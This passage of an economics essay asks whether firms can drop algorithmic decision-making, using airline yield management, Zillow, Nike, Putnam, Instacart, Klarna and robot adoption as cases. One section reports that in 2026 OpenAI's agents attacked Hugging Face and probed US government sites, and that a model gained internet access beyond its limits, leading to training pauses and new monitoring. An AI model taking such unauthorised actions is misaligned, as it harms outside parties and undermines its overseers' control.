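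In 1972, Littlewood, who worked at BOAC, proposed a rule for two fares. The airline should accept a discount booking as long as the discount fare exceeds what it can expect to earn by keeping the seat for a full-fare passenger. Let *d* be the discount fare, *f* the full fare and *D* the number of people who will want to pay the full fare. The airline holds back *y* seats, where

P(*D* ≥ *y*) = *d* / *f*.

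The left side is the chance of selling the last of these seats at full fare. Multiplying it by *f* gives the average revenue from holding that seat back, which at this point equals the fare *d* a discount passenger would pay today.

Suppose a plane has 100 seats, the fares are $100 and $300, and more than enough people want the discount fare to fill the plane. Suppose also that full-fare demand follows a bell-shaped normal distribution with an average of 30 passengers and a standard deviation of 10, so it falls between 20 and 40 on about two flights in three. The airline should hold back seats for full-fare passengers until the chance of selling the last one at $300 falls to one third, which happens at about 34 seats.

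The other 66 seats bring in $6,600. Of the 34 seats held back, an average of nearly 28 sell at full fare and bring in about $8,300. Together the seats bring in $14,900, compared with $10,000 if the airline sold every seat at $100.

This difference can let a high-cost airline beat a lower-cost one. Suppose the flight costs American $12,000 and People Express, with lower wages and busier planes, only $9,000. American can advertise the $100 fare and still earn a profit of $2,900. People Express earns $1,000 if its plane is full. But if a quarter of its passengers switch to airlines that charge the same fare and serve free coffee, its revenue falls to $7,500 and it loses $1,500.

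Smith and colleagues divided American's full problem into three parts. The system decided how many discount seats to offer, how far to overbook each flight to allow for passengers who don't turn up, and how to divide seats between passengers taking a single flight and those connecting to another.

### What People Express lost, and when

Reports from the time do not fit Burr's account well. The table combines figures from four of them: the company history *People Express Airlines, Inc*, Time's *Air Pocket in the Revolution*, the travel writer Taylor's *The Rise and Fall of People Express*, and the Los Angeles Times' *People Express*.

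| Period | Result | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| October to December 1984 | Operating loss of $14.2m | Before American's new fares |
| January to June 1985 | Loss of $5.7m | American's fares on sale; profit in the second quarter |
| January to March 1986 | Loss of $53m | After People Express bought Frontier Airlines |
| April to June 1986 | Loss of $74.5m | $32.7m of it from Frontier |

So People Express was losing money before American's fares appeared, and Taylor reports that it also made a tiny loss in its first year. In the worst quarter in the table, it lost an average of about $25m a month, half of Burr's figure, or $14m a month without Frontier.

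The evidence for the loss in 1984 is imperfect, because the company history also describes rivals complaining about American to the Civil Aeronautics Board in 1985, after the board had closed at the end of 1984. But The Christian Science Monitor's *The people at People Express say 'bye to a dream* also dates People Express's difficulties to 1984, when larger airlines were finding ways to match its fares.

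American's fares hurt People Express, which lost $20m in a matter of weeks, according to *Hard Landing*. That is consistent with a much smaller loss for the half-year, because the airline was profitable again by the spring, after Burr froze salaries and slowed its expansion. Some of the winter loss may have been seasonal. The Los Angeles Times reported that People Express had never made money between October and March, though the company history counts seven consecutive profitable quarters before late 1984, which must include at least one winter.

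The airline was also adding seats faster than it could fill them. It increased capacity by 124% in 1984 and by 63% in 1985, to more than three and a half times the level of two years earlier. Traffic still grew by about 42% in 1985, while American's fares were on sale. It might have grown faster without those fares, but it would have had to grow by 63% to keep the planes as full as before. In the first quarter of 1986, People Express filled 60.2% of its seats and needed to fill 69.8% to break even.

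Better pricing could have closed that gap. For every 100 seats, People Express carried about 60 passengers at an average fare of $100, so it took in about $6,000 and spent nearly $7,000. If five of those passengers had paid $300 instead of $100, they would have made up the difference. Littlewood's rule would not have brought in those higher fares. With 40% of seats empty, most flights already had room for late bookings, so holding seats back would seldom have attracted anyone new. People Express needed passengers who would pay more, and ticket conditions that kept them from buying the cheap fare.

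People Express had few such passengers. A fund manager told The Christian Science Monitor that business customers would not fly with it when United charged roughly the same fare and offered more. Travel agents made only about 20% of the airline's bookings, compared with around 80% at most major airlines, and callers often got a busy signal. According to the Los Angeles Times, observers estimated that upgrading to full service would cost $100m, which the airline did not have.

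People Express had recently spent almost that much cash on Frontier, a Denver airline. It bought Frontier in late 1985 for $309m, including a little under $100m in cash, and Frontier then lost about $60m by June 1986. That cash and Frontier's losses would together have covered the rest of the company's losses for about eleven months at the rate of that spring. Frontier was the smallest of three airlines with hubs in Denver, and in early 1986 it filled only 67% of its seats when it needed 90% to break even. United agreed to buy Frontier for $145m and immediately paid $58m of that for some of its gates and planes, but pulled out because it could not agree with its pilots' union on pay for Frontier's pilots. Frontier went into bankruptcy, and People Express never received the rest of the money.

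Larger airlines were also losing heavily. Time reported that in the first quarter of 1986 United lost $103m, Pan American $118m and TWA $170m, while American made only $4.2m. Analysts quoted in newspapers thought the big airlines were prepared to lose money for as long as it took to beat People Express. Their reserves therefore helped them match its fares, regardless of how much their software contributed.

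The fare war also reduced the value of yield management, because only about 11% of American passengers paid full fare between January and May 1986. If full-fare demand in the earlier example averages 11 passengers with a standard deviation of 4, the airline should hold back about 13 seats. Its revenue is then 18% higher than if it sold every seat at the discount, instead of 49% higher.

Yield management probably made it cheaper for American to match low fares, and harder for People Express to recover. But it does not explain why People Express was already losing money in 1984, or why it returned to profit a few months after the new fares appeared and then lost far more in 1986. Its rapid expansion and purchase of Frontier fit that timing better.

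### Never having the software and giving it up

People Express had no yield management software for nearly all of its existence. Its collapse is therefore poor evidence of what a firm would lose by switching such software off, even if American's software had caused all of it. Surveys that compare firms with and without AI have the same limitation.

An airline that gave up yield management in 1985 would still have had most of what People Express lacked: business customers, travel agents, a reservations computer, records of past bookings and discount tickets with conditions attached. Its staff could have set the number of discount seats themselves. The next table uses the earlier example to show how much setting the wrong number would cost.

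| Seats held back for full-fare passengers | Average revenue per flight |
|---|---|
| None | $10,000 |
| 20 | $13,750 |
| 30 | $14,800 |
| 34 (Littlewood's rule) | $14,900 |
| 50 | $13,970 |

A clerk who held back 30 seats, the average number of full-fare passengers, would earn the airline only about $100 less than the rule does. The airline that sells every seat at $100 earns $4,900 less than it would with the rule. Most of the gain therefore comes from having two fares and a sensible guess at full-fare demand, and an airline could keep both if it switched its software off.

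The guess is harder when flights differ. Suppose full-fare demand averages 20 on half of the flights and 40 on the others. Under Littlewood's rule, the airline would hold back 24 seats on the quiet flights and 44 on the busy ones. A clerk who held back 34 on every flight would earn the airline about $500 less per flight, or 3.5%. McGill and van Ryzin write that no fixed percentage worked for every flight at real airlines, because bookings varied with the season, day of the week, hour and route.

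A loss of 3.5% of revenue is more serious for an airline than for a shop, because a plane costs almost as much to fly with an empty seat as with a full one. An airline with a 5% profit margin would lose about 70% of its profit, and one with a 3% margin would make a loss. An airline with no rivals would also lose money by misjudging demand, so much of this loss would not be a competitive penalty. Competition would add to the loss if rivals spent their extra revenue on lower fares or better service and attracted the airline's passengers.

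Fifty people at Delta Air Lines used to decide by instinct how many discount seats to offer on 550,000 flights a year. Bob Cross, who helped to change that, described the old method in a profile by HSMAI, a hotel industry association. Each person handled 11,000 flights a year on average, which left about eleven minutes per flight if they worked 2,000 hours. Software to support these decisions raised Delta's revenue by $300m in its first year, according to the profile.

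Cross went on to found a consulting company in the field, so he had a reason to make the results sound impressive. His figures also compare the software with a badly overstretched department. To give every flight an hour of attention, Delta would have needed 275 people, who would have cost $27.5m a year even at $100,000 each. A department of that size might have captured some of the $300m without any software.

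Going back to that method became harder as the systems grew. Airlines in the United States changed 30,000 prices a day in 1989, and by the 1990s a large reservations system could receive 5,000 booking requests a second, as McGill and van Ryzin report. No person could answer those requests, but the yield management software of the time only set limits in advance. The reservations computer then checked whether a fare was still open for each request. People could go back to setting the limits and leave that check to the computer.

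Connecting passengers would be much harder to manage without software. Someone who flies from Boston to Los Angeles through Dallas takes up a seat on two flights and may displace a better-paying passenger on either, who may also have been planning to connect. In the late 1990s, a system shared by United, Lufthansa and SAS covered 4,000 flights and 350,000 passenger itineraries a day. An airline that flew mostly between pairs of cities could do without this kind of software more easily than one with a large hub.

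### Southwest and National Car Rental

Southwest Airlines also charged low fares, and it made $7.1m in the first quarter of 1986, more than American did. In *Hard Landing*, a member of American's pricing department describes People Express as having Southwest's philosophy but not its brains. If Southwest sold its cheap seats without yield management, its profit would show that an airline could survive the fare war without it.

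Southwest's quarterly profit does not show how it managed its fares. The airline had charged less for evening and weekend flights since the early 1970s, which separates many holidaymakers from business travellers without any forecasting. But People Express also had cheaper off-peak fares, so off-peak discounts do not explain why Southwest made money and People Express did not.

People Express's choice of routes may explain more. Taylor points out that the airline did well on routes such as Newark to Buffalo, where it had little competition and filled around three quarters of its seats. He thinks the major airlines would probably have left it alone if it had kept to such routes. Instead it flew to Chicago, Dallas and Atlanta, where United, American and Delta defended their business. A firm can sometimes avoid competing against better software by choosing its market, as fund managers do when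 they hold shares for years rather than compete to trade microseconds faster.

National Car Rental's history suggests that a late adopter could catch up. The company was close to liquidation in 1993 and returned to profit after it introduced revenue management, another name for yield management. McGill and van Ryzin cite Geraghty and Johnson's (1997) account of the case. A rental company has much the same problem as an airline, because an idle car earns nothing that day, and a car rented cheaply for a week is unavailable to a business customer who needs it on Wednesday.

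National adopted these methods about twenty years after Littlewood proposed his rule, and still survived. But a company in such trouble usually changes many things at once, so the software may not account for all of the improvement. Like American's $1.4bn, the recovery is evidence only of a gain from adopting these methods.

### Airline pricing since then

Airlines still divide these decisions between people and software. *Organizational Structure and Pricing* (Hortaçsu, Natan and colleagues, 2024) studies one large American airline using its internal data and models. The airline's network planning, pricing and revenue management departments each supply figures to a formula called Expected Marginal Seat Revenue, which extends Littlewood's comparison from two fares to many.

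The departments and the formula did not work well together. A 2022 version of *Organizational Structure and Pricing* reports that the airline's forecasts were persistently biased and that its teams did not properly allow for one another's errors. The airline also set prices without considering that a change in one price affects demand for its other products. Correcting one team's mistakes alone would have made little difference.

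Competition had therefore not forced this airline to price perfectly. It stayed large while making errors that a well-designed system would avoid, perhaps because its rivals made similar ones. An airline that handed part of the process back to people might lose less than a comparison with ideal software suggests. Passengers might not want ideal software either, since Hortaçsu and colleagues calculate that overall welfare would have been lower if a single, fully rational decision-maker had set the prices than under the airline's actual methods.

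Delta is testing a newer kind of pricing software from Fetcherr, an Israeli company. In November 2024, Fetcherr's tools priced about 1% of Delta's network, according to AirlineGeeks' *Delta Expanding Use of AI to Set Ticket Prices*. One Mile at a Time's *Delta Using AI For Pricing Tickets, To Manipulate Market, Increase Profits* reported that the share was about 3% of the domestic network by July 2025, and that Delta's president, Glen Hauenstein, hoped to reach 20% by the end of the year. Fortune's *Delta moves toward eliminating set prices in favor of AI* (2025) quotes him saying early results showed "amazingly favorable unit revenues", though he gave no figure.

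Hauenstein also spoke of eventually offering a price to "you, the individual". Three senators objected, and Delta (2025) replied that it had no plans to set individual prices from personal data. It said its analysts oversee and adjust the software's recommendations. According to Xataka's *Las aerolíneas están a un paso de empezar a meter precios dinámicos*, Delta says the system changes how many seats are available at each price. If so, the system makes the same kind of decision as Littlewood's rule, with far more data.

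Delta could easily end a trial of this size. In July 2025, most of its flights still used the older methods, and its analysts were still at work. Delta would go back to earlier software and rules written by people. *Dynamic AI pricing could mean fewer cheap airline seats for travellers*, in The Business Times, mentions one such rule, which raises fares by 20% once a flight is a quarter full. Going back would be harder if Fetcherr's tools had covered the whole network for ten years and Delta had stopped training people to write such rules.

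Delta could also use a trial to measure what it would lose by withdrawing the software. It could remove the software from a random selection of routes where rivals use similar tools, then compare revenue and passenger numbers with those on the routes that keep it. Nearly a dozen airlines use Fetcherr's software, and older suppliers now sell AI pricing too. Fetcherr says that its software raises revenue mainly by filling more seats, rather than by raising fares. If that is right, an airline that withdrew the software would lose some passengers to rivals if the extra passengers had come from other airlines, but it would suffer little competitive disadvantage if they would otherwise have stayed at home.

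American regulators are examining the data that such systems use. On 28 October 2026, the FTC (2026), the federal consumer protection agency, announced that it had ordered nine companies to explain how they use personal data to set prices or pay. The companies include Delta, United and JetBlue, according to the Los Angeles Times' *FTC orders Walmart, Delta and others to share how they use personal* (2026). JetBlue said its fares depend on demand and seat availability and are the same for everyone. A ban on using personal data to set fares would therefore change little for airlines that price as Delta and JetBlue say they do, and they could keep their software.

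Delta's chief executive, Ed Bastian, expects AI to do much more than improve pricing. Fisher (2026), in *Delta’s AI Ambition Puts Dynamic Pricing Back Under Scrutiny*, quotes him as saying that better decisions across the business, including maintenance and crew scheduling, could raise Delta's profit margin from 10% to 15%. This is only a hope, but suppose every airline achieved the same improvement and competition then forced them to pass all of it on to passengers through lower fares. Delta's margin would return to about 10%. If Delta alone then gave up the software, its margin would fall to about 5%, but it could stay in business. An airline that started with a margin of 4% would make a loss if it did the same.

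## Firms that gave up algorithmic decision-making

A company that stops using a pricing, trading or purchasing system can return to human judgement, install a different system, close that line of business, or pause the system and restart it later. Only a return to human judgement fully tests effective revocability. If a grocer switches off its bread-ordering software and has its own buyers take over while rivals keep their software, it will eventually find out what human judgement costs it. It won't learn this by buying another vendor's program, dropping bread or restarting the software after a fortnight. Few of the best-known exits were returns to human judgement.

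| Firm | What software or AI did | Why the firm stopped | What replaced it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zillow, 2021 | Valued the homes that Zillow bought | Heavy losses | Nothing, as Zillow closed the business |
| Nike, 2001 | Forecast demand for shoes | Wrong factory orders | Another planning system |
| Putnam, 2008 | Helped to choose shares | Poor returns | Fund managers |
| Instacart, 2025 | Tested prices on shoppers | Public outcry | One price per item in each shop |
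| Klarna, 2025 | Answered customers' questions | Poor quality | The same AI, with more people |
| OpenAI, 2026 | Wrote code and ran experiments | Safety incidents | The same work under tighter controls |

### Zillow stops buying homes

Zillow, an American property website, began buying homes in 2018 to renovate and resell. It used software to estimate the price each home would sell for. From February 2021, Zillow treated its published online estimate, the Zestimate, as an opening cash offer for some homes.

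Zillow bought 9,680 homes in the third quarter of 2021 and sold only 3,032 (Michigan Public, 2021). In October, it stopped signing new contracts until the end of the year, blaming a backlog of renovations. It made the pause permanent in November, when it had about 7,000 homes to sell for $2.8bn, according to National Mortgage Professional's *Zillow Closing Zillow Offers, Laying Off Staff*.

Zillow Group (2021) wrote down the value of its homes by about $304m, or about $31,000 for each home it bought in the quarter, because it had paid more for them than it now expected to sell them for. It expected to lose at least another $240m in the following quarter and planned to cut a quarter of its staff. Its chief executive, Rich Barton, said that home prices were far harder to forecast than the company had anticipated. But Zillow also lacked the capacity to renovate and resell homes quickly, and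 even a good forecast can turn out wrong when a home waits months for a builder.

When Zillow left home-buying, it gave up a segment that had brought in $2.7bn in the first nine months of 2021, about 63% of the company's revenue. The segment lost $539m before tax over the same period, while the rest of the company earned $272m. It had already lost $118m in the first half of the year, before the write-down. Opendoor, Zillow's largest rival in home-buying, could therefore take over all of these sales without reducing Zillow's profit.

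Opendoor kept buying homes after Zillow stopped. It reported losses of about $1.4bn in 2022, when the American housing market weakened, $275m in 2023 and $392m in 2024. Zillow lost between about $100m and $160m in each of those years. The comparison is rough, because Zillow also had a large advertising business, but nothing in it suggests that leaving hurt Zillow. Redfin, another property website, closed its own home-buying arm in late 2022.

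Zillow kept its pricing software. *Zillow sees revenue tick up as tension mounts over iBuyer fallout* (Dalrymple, 2021) reports that Barton told investors the company would continue to invest in the Zestimate. Home owners could still look up the estimates, but Zillow no longer risked its own money on them. To test whether it could take the decisions back, Zillow would have had to keep buying homes at prices set by human valuers while Opendoor used software. It might have lost money that way too, since people also find it hard to predict what a house will sell for in six months.

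### Nike changes its planning software

In 2000, Nike began having trouble with software from i2 that forecast demand for each shoe and helped turn the forecasts into factory orders. According to *Nike Rebounds*, an article in CIO magazine, two of the i2 programs stored data in different formats. The system ignored some orders, duplicated others and deleted order data after six to eight weeks, so planners could not look up what they had asked a factory to make. Factories produced thousands too many Air Garnett shoes and thousands too few Air Jordans.

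Nike lost more than $100m in sales, about 1% of its yearly total. Nike and i2 blamed each other, and i2's executives attributed the failure to Nike's customised installation. While Nike repaired the system, its staff moved data from one program to the other by hand, sometimes every week.

In the spring of 2001, Nike moved its short- and medium-range planning for shoes to a system from the German company SAP, but kept i2's forecasts for clothing. The SAP system relied more on orders and invoices than on predictions, which suited Nike because shops ordered 90% of their Nike shoes six months ahead. The shops' own buyers therefore did much of the guessing about what teenagers would want. A company can drop forecasting software at little cost if its customers order this far ahead, but a supermarket can't because its customers don't order in advance.

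Nike had also kept about 200 planners, who checked the computer's figures and relied more on their own judgement for new products than for steady sellers. This is consistent with the experiment at a car parts retailer, in which merchants did better than software on parts whose sales were still growing. However, Nike's managers did not think people could plan by intuition alone with 120,000 products and four seasons a year.

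By 2003, Nike was reporting its highest profit margins ever for a third quarter. But it sold and replaced its stock more slowly than Reebok or K-Swiss, at 4.34 times a year compared with 5.07 and 4.47. Reebok had spent years struggling with an early, unreliable version of SAP's software for clothing and shoe companies, and it had not gone back to manual planning either.

Nike's case shows that a large firm can replace a bad system without lasting harm. Its 32% share of the world market for athletic shoes, almost double that of Adidas, helped it absorb the loss. The i2 system was also a small part of a computing project that eventually cost $500m. Nike put the system's cost at $10m, though Baseline gives about $40m. Nike never considered abandoning the whole project.

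### Putnam puts fund managers in charge

Putnam Investments, a Boston fund company, came closer to a real return to human judgement. In November 2008, its new chief executive, Robert Reynolds, announced that fund managers would make the final investment decisions. PLANADVISER's *Putnam Announces Equity Restructuring* quotes him as saying that statistical models would remain "a support mechanism rather than … a decision process". Putnam made this change while many other investment companies continued to let models choose shares.

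Putnam dismissed 47 people, including 17 quantitative researchers, according to Financial Planning's *Putnam Investments Restructures Equity Unit*. But it also dismissed 12 fund managers, because it was replacing teams with a single manager for each fund. Reynolds then hired replacements, many of them former colleagues from Fidelity, another fund company, according to Institutional Investor's *Can Robert Reynolds Save Putnam*.

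Putnam found these people quickly. American Banker's *For Putnam Chief, Changes Go Beyond Just Expense Cuts* lists five managers Putnam had hired from three competitors within four months. Putnam could hire them because other companies still employed and trained people to pick shares. If the whole industry had handed these decisions to models ten years earlier, Putnam might have had nobody to hire. Kulveit and colleagues warn about this loss of skills, which had not happened in fund management by 2008.

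Putnam had little to lose by changing its methods. InvestmentNews' *Putnam CEO Bob Reynolds off to a strong start, but challenges remain* (2010) reports that Putnam's funds ranked 57th among 61 fund companies in 2008 performance. Customers had been withdrawing money since a scandal in 2003. By June 2010, observers saw signs of recovery, but it is impossible to tell how much came from reducing the role of the models, because Putnam also had new managers and paid full bonuses only to those whose three-year returns were in the top quarter of comparable funds.

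The company's record is also harder to follow because it merged six share funds into larger ones, as ThinkAdvisor's *Putnam to Merge Six Equity Funds and Lay Off 47* (2008) reports. Suppose one fund has returned 2% a year and another 8%, and the company merges the weaker one into the stronger. Customers will then see only the 8% record. A researcher who studies only the funds that still exist will overestimate how well the company did.

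Putnam did not give up models for good. InvestmentNews' *Putnam CEO* later reported plans for a series of quantitative funds. Putnam stayed in business under its own name and has belonged to the investment company Franklin Templeton since 2024. Franklin Templeton's *Putnam Investments* now describes Putnam's research as "hybrid" and "fundamental", which suggests that people still study individual companies. A fund company can therefore keep people in charge of choosing shares for many years, though this case provides little evidence about businesses that compete on speed.

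### Instacart and Klarna

Instacart, an American grocery delivery company, stopped using a pricing tool that may have been working as intended. It had bought Eversight, a maker of software for price experiments, for $59m in 2022, according to SiliconANGLE's *Instacart shuts down dynamic AI pricing experiments following scrutiny of its tests* (2025). AP's *Instacart ends program where users see different prices for the same item* (2025) explains that the tests let shops learn what customers would pay. A shop might show a box of cereal at $4.00 to one group of shoppers and at $4.40 to another. If nearly as many people buy it at the higher price, the shop can raise its profit by charging more.

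In December 2025, a study by Consumer Reports and two other non-profit groups found that some Instacart shoppers saw prices up to 23% higher than others did for the same item in the same shop. The FTC questioned Instacart about its pricing tool (Reuters, *Instacart Ends AI-Based Variable Pricing After Consumer Ire*, 2025). Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer demanded action from regulators (Senate Democrats, *Leader Schumer Statement After Instacart Ended All Item Price Tests*). On 22 December, Instacart ended all item price tests on its platform.

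Instacart's concession was limited. The company says that only a small number of retailers had taken part and that the tests did not use personal data. Retailers had always set their own prices on the platform, and they may still charge different prices in different shops. A chain can therefore test the cereal at $4.00 in one shop and $4.40 in another. It will learn more slowly because the two shops have different customers, but it can still learn much of what the tests were meant to show. Instacart's decision does not require retailers to set those prices by hand.

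Any cost of ending Instacart's price tests would fall mostly on the retailers that used the results. They would be at a disadvantage if rivals elsewhere kept testing prices on individual shoppers and learned faster, but those rivals would risk the same outcry. Customers' objections can make an automated practice expensive to keep, and Instacart may have saved more by ending the tests than it lost. Firms would find it much harder to avoid a competitive disadvantage if they gave up a practice that customers never notice.

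Klarna, a Swedish payments company, is an example outside pricing, trading and procurement. In February 2024, it said that an AI assistant was handling two thirds of its customer-service chats and doing the work of 700 full-time staff. In May 2025, its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said that too much emphasis on cost had lowered the quality of service. Klarna began recruiting people again so that customers could always speak to a person. It kept the assistant, which it said was doing the work of 853 staff by late 2025.

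Klarna's revenue continued to grow, but this doesn't show what the company would have lost without AI, because it was adding people to a service that remained largely automated. A shop with pricing software could similarly take back only some decisions. It could have its staff set prices for the few hundred products that customers care about most and leave the rest to the software.

### OpenAI's pauses

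In 2026, OpenAI repeatedly paused the use of its own AI agents for some of its research. It did this for safety rather than profit, while facing strong competition from companies such as Anthropic and Google. The table lists the pauses OpenAI has described.

| What OpenAI stopped | When | What it restored |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use of an agent built for very long tasks | Before July | Limited access, several weeks before 20 July |
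| Research work in which its most capable models could run code or reach the internet | From July | A restricted service fairly quickly, then one project at a time |
| Some training of its latest models | Two weeks in July and August | Smaller runs first, and the largest on 28 August |
| Training and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days in September | Both, on 1 October |

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the earliest pause. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the next two, which followed the discovery in July that OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Some smaller experimental training runs were still on hold on 1 September, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). The September pause came after another model gained limited access to the internet. The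 Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) gives the date training resumed, and ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company on how long the pause lasted.

OpenAI did not go back to doing this research without AI. In mid-August, when many restrictions were still in force, its agents did 3.1 working days of work for every day a person in its research department worked, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). Researchers also ran more experiments per person that month than in any other month since the company began counting in January 2025. People still chose the research priorities, as they had before the pauses.

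The company also moved work from restricted models to others. On 7 August, it tightened the rules for Astra, then its most advanced model. Over the following week, the computing power assigned to Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, while the amount assigned to other models rose by 17.2%, making up for about 85% of the fall. These percentages imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the total, and that the total fell by only about 2%. A company with several models can stop using its best one and still keep its equipment busy, much as a shop can switch to an older pricing program.

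OpenAI reports that the pauses still caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". It estimates that its new monitoring, which continues after the pauses, adds about 20% to the cost of running the monitored models. Experts who spoke to Fortune put the computing cost of investigating the July attack at between $4m and $15m. But Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that work on customer-facing products continued during the August restrictions. OpenAI mainly lost research time, whereas a retailer that switched off its pricing software could lose sales the same day.

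The heads of both OpenAI and its main rival, Anthropic, had called for the industry to slow down, according to *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026). Anthropic told journalists that it had delayed a stage of training to improve safety, and it temporarily suspended some tests that gave its models internet access. *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (Exame, 2026) reports these steps and adds that neither company had announced a general halt. OpenAI postponed GPT-6.1 Astra and released its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November.

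OpenAI's pause shows that a company in a very competitive industry can stop some of its most valuable work for days or weeks and release a new model soon afterwards. This counts against the strongest version of the argument, in which competition makes even a short pause impossible. But the pause doesn't show that OpenAI could have kept its agents switched off for three years while Anthropic used its own. OpenAI had said it would resume once it had better safeguards, so its staff and investors had no reason to plan for a lasting stop. The company also expects to have to pause again.

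### Why the survivors are a poor sample

Zillow, Nike and Putnam gave up or demoted systems that were performing badly. Withdrawal is easy for a firm in that position because it has no profitable advantage to lose. These exits show that firms can recognise a failing system and stop relying on it, but they don't show that a firm could give up a system that was making it money.

An overall survival rate can hide the risk of giving up profitable software. Suppose 100 firms take decisions back from software. The software was losing money at 80 of them, and 72 of these survive. It was profitable at the other 20, and only 8 of these survive. The overall survival rate is 80%, even though 60% of the firms that gave up profitable software failed. A researcher who interviewed only the 80 survivors would miss all the failures, and 90% of the firms in the sample would be ones that were better off without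 the software.

Firms that failed after returning to human judgement are easy to miss, because a bankruptcy usually has several causes and few people will attribute it to that change. Companies can also collapse before they have a working system to give up, and these count as failed adoptions. For example, CIO reports that the drug wholesaler FoxMeyer and the food company Tri-Valley Growers never got their new business software working properly, and that this contributed to their closure.

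The public record also omits firms that withdrew quietly. A shop that changes its pricing vendor has no reason to tell the press, and a landlord can drop rent-setting software without its tenants noticing. Some of these firms probably went back to human judgement and did perfectly well. The record could therefore make withdrawal look safer or more dangerous than it is, depending on whether it omits more failures or more uneventful successes.

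The recorded cases also involve large companies. Zillow had $3.2bn in cash and investments when it left home-buying, and Nike could treat a loss of $100m in sales as a temporary setback. A small online seller that lost 1% of its sales might cope equally well, but one that had to write off several months of stock might not have the money to try again. Newspapers would be unlikely to report either outcome.

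### What a decisive case would look like

A decisive case would be a firm that returns decisions from a profitable algorithm to people while its rivals keep their software. The firm's reason for the change should be unrelated to how well the algorithm performs. For example, a new owner might object to it on principle, or a vendor might end its contract with that firm alone after a dispute. A researcher would then have to follow the firm for several years, even if it shrank or went bankrupt.

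The firm's accounts would have to separate the profit lost through worse decisions from the profit lost as customers moved to rivals. Suppose a chain of shops earns $20m a year with pricing software. It lets staff set prices in randomly chosen shops for a month, and the results suggest that the whole chain would earn $15m a year that way. It then switches the software off everywhere. By the third year, when it has finished hiring and training, it earns $11m. Less profitable pricing accounts for about $5m of the $9m fall, and would probably have reduced profit even if rivals had switched off their software too. If nothing else has changed, the other $4m is a reasonable estimate of what the chain lost as customers gradually moved to those rivals.

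Such a chain would have given up almost half its profit but still earned $11m a year, so it could have taken its decisions back from the software, though at a high cost. If it had owed its lenders $12m a year, it would have had to restore the software or close. A researcher would need to study several firms with different debts and margins before drawing conclusions about an industry.

None of the six companies meets these conditions. Putnam returned decisions to people while rivals kept their models, but its results had already been poor and it changed too much else at the same time. Instacart may have given up something useful, but only for a few retailers and without requiring anyone to set prices by hand. The Australian fuel retailer that lost its feed of rivals' prices comes closer than any of the six, but it lost only information, so its case does not show what a firm would lose by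 handing decisions back to people.

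## Statistics on firms that do not adopt AI or stop using it

When a single company stops using software, its later results usually have several causes. Statistics on thousands of firms can average out many of these causes. The most detailed statistics come from manufacturing, where economists have recorded which firms bought robots and what happened to competitors that did not. Statistics on AI are newer and mostly show how many firms use it.

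### Manufacturers without robots in Spain and France

*Robots and Firms* (Koch, Manuylov and Smolka, 2021) uses a yearly survey of about 1,900 Spanish manufacturers from 1990 to 2016. Firms reported every four years whether they used robots, and the share using them rose from about 6% in 1990 to more than 20% in 2014. Among almost 100 firms surveyed throughout the period, those that had adopted robots by 1998 increased employment by more than 50% between 1998 and 2016, while those that never adopted robots cut it by more than 20%.

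This gap overstates the effect of robots, because the adopters were stronger firms before they bought any. They produced more, had more productive workers and were more likely to export. A firm with a good product and a full order book has more reason to buy a robot, and it would probably have taken customers from weaker rivals even without buying one.

Koch and colleagues therefore followed the same firms over time as robot users' share of their industry's sales grew. When that share rises from zero to half, firms without robots lose about 10% of their jobs. Estimates in a 2020 draft of the paper imply that they also lose 11% to 13% of their output. However, when the researchers instead measure the spread of robots by the number in each industry, these losses are no longer statistically distinguishable from zero, although adopters still do better than non-adopters. The evidence on survival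 is even weaker. In the draft's introduction, they report significantly more closures among non-adopters as robots spread, but in the results section they call the evidence weak.

Acemoglu, Lelarge and Restrepo (2020), in *Competing with Robots*, found losses of a similar size in France. Among about 55,000 manufacturers, they identified 598 that bought robots between 2010 and 2015. For every extra 10 percentage points of a firm's competition that came from these buyers, its employment fell by 2.5% over the five years. Its value added (sales minus the cost of materials and other inputs) fell by 2.1%, but this estimate is too imprecise to rule out no effect.

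These figures give large firms more weight. When all firms are weighted equally, employment and value added each fall by about 1%. For a rise of 50 percentage points, as in the Spanish example, the two methods imply that a French firm would lose between 5% and 12% of its jobs. The true losses may be larger, because the sample includes only firms that were active throughout the period and so leaves out any that closed after losing their customers to rivals with robots.

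In France, too, adoption was closely linked to size. Of the 21 manufacturers with more than 5,000 workers, 12 bought robots, compared with 37 of the roughly 34,000 with ten or fewer workers. Acemoglu and colleagues adjusted for firms' initial size and productivity, but they could not observe everything that makes a firm likely to grow. Some of the losses they link to robots may instead come from competing with better-run firms.

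If the grocer in the earlier example lost 12% of its sales while its rent and wages stayed the same, it would cost the grocer $3m a year, more than its profit. But robots spread through Spanish industry over more than 25 years, so firms without them had time to cut costs. A firm that gave up automation after its rivals had adopted it might lose customers much faster.

### Manufacturers that gave up their robots

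During the Spanish survey, 644 firms started using robots. Of these, 397 kept them, 177 later gave them up and 70 alternated between using and not using them. Stopping was therefore common, at least for robots. Nearly two in five of these firms stopped at least once, and they were still in business when they next answered the question.

The survey could still make giving up robots look safer than it was. Because firms reported their robot use only every four years, a firm that gave up robots and closed two years later would count as having kept them. Some firms may also have stopped making the product that needed robots, or paid a supplier to make it, rather than returning the work to their own staff.

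Koch and colleagues looked for reasons why firms stopped using robots. They found that smaller firms were somewhat more likely to stop, but saw no other significant differences between firms that stopped and firms that continued. To estimate the competitive penalty of stopping, a researcher would have to follow these firms' profits afterwards and compare industries where most rivals had robots with industries where few did.

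### Why robots may be a poor guide to AI

Robots hurt competitors mainly by lowering the production costs of the firms that adopt them. Acemoglu and colleagues estimate that French exporters that adopted robots cut their export prices by between 1% and 6%, depending on the method, though several estimates are imprecise. Software that orders stock or negotiates with suppliers may have a similar effect, because it also lowers a firm's costs. Pricing software can instead raise rivals' prices, so the losses of manufacturers without robots are weak evidence of what happens to a petrol station that sets its prices by hand.

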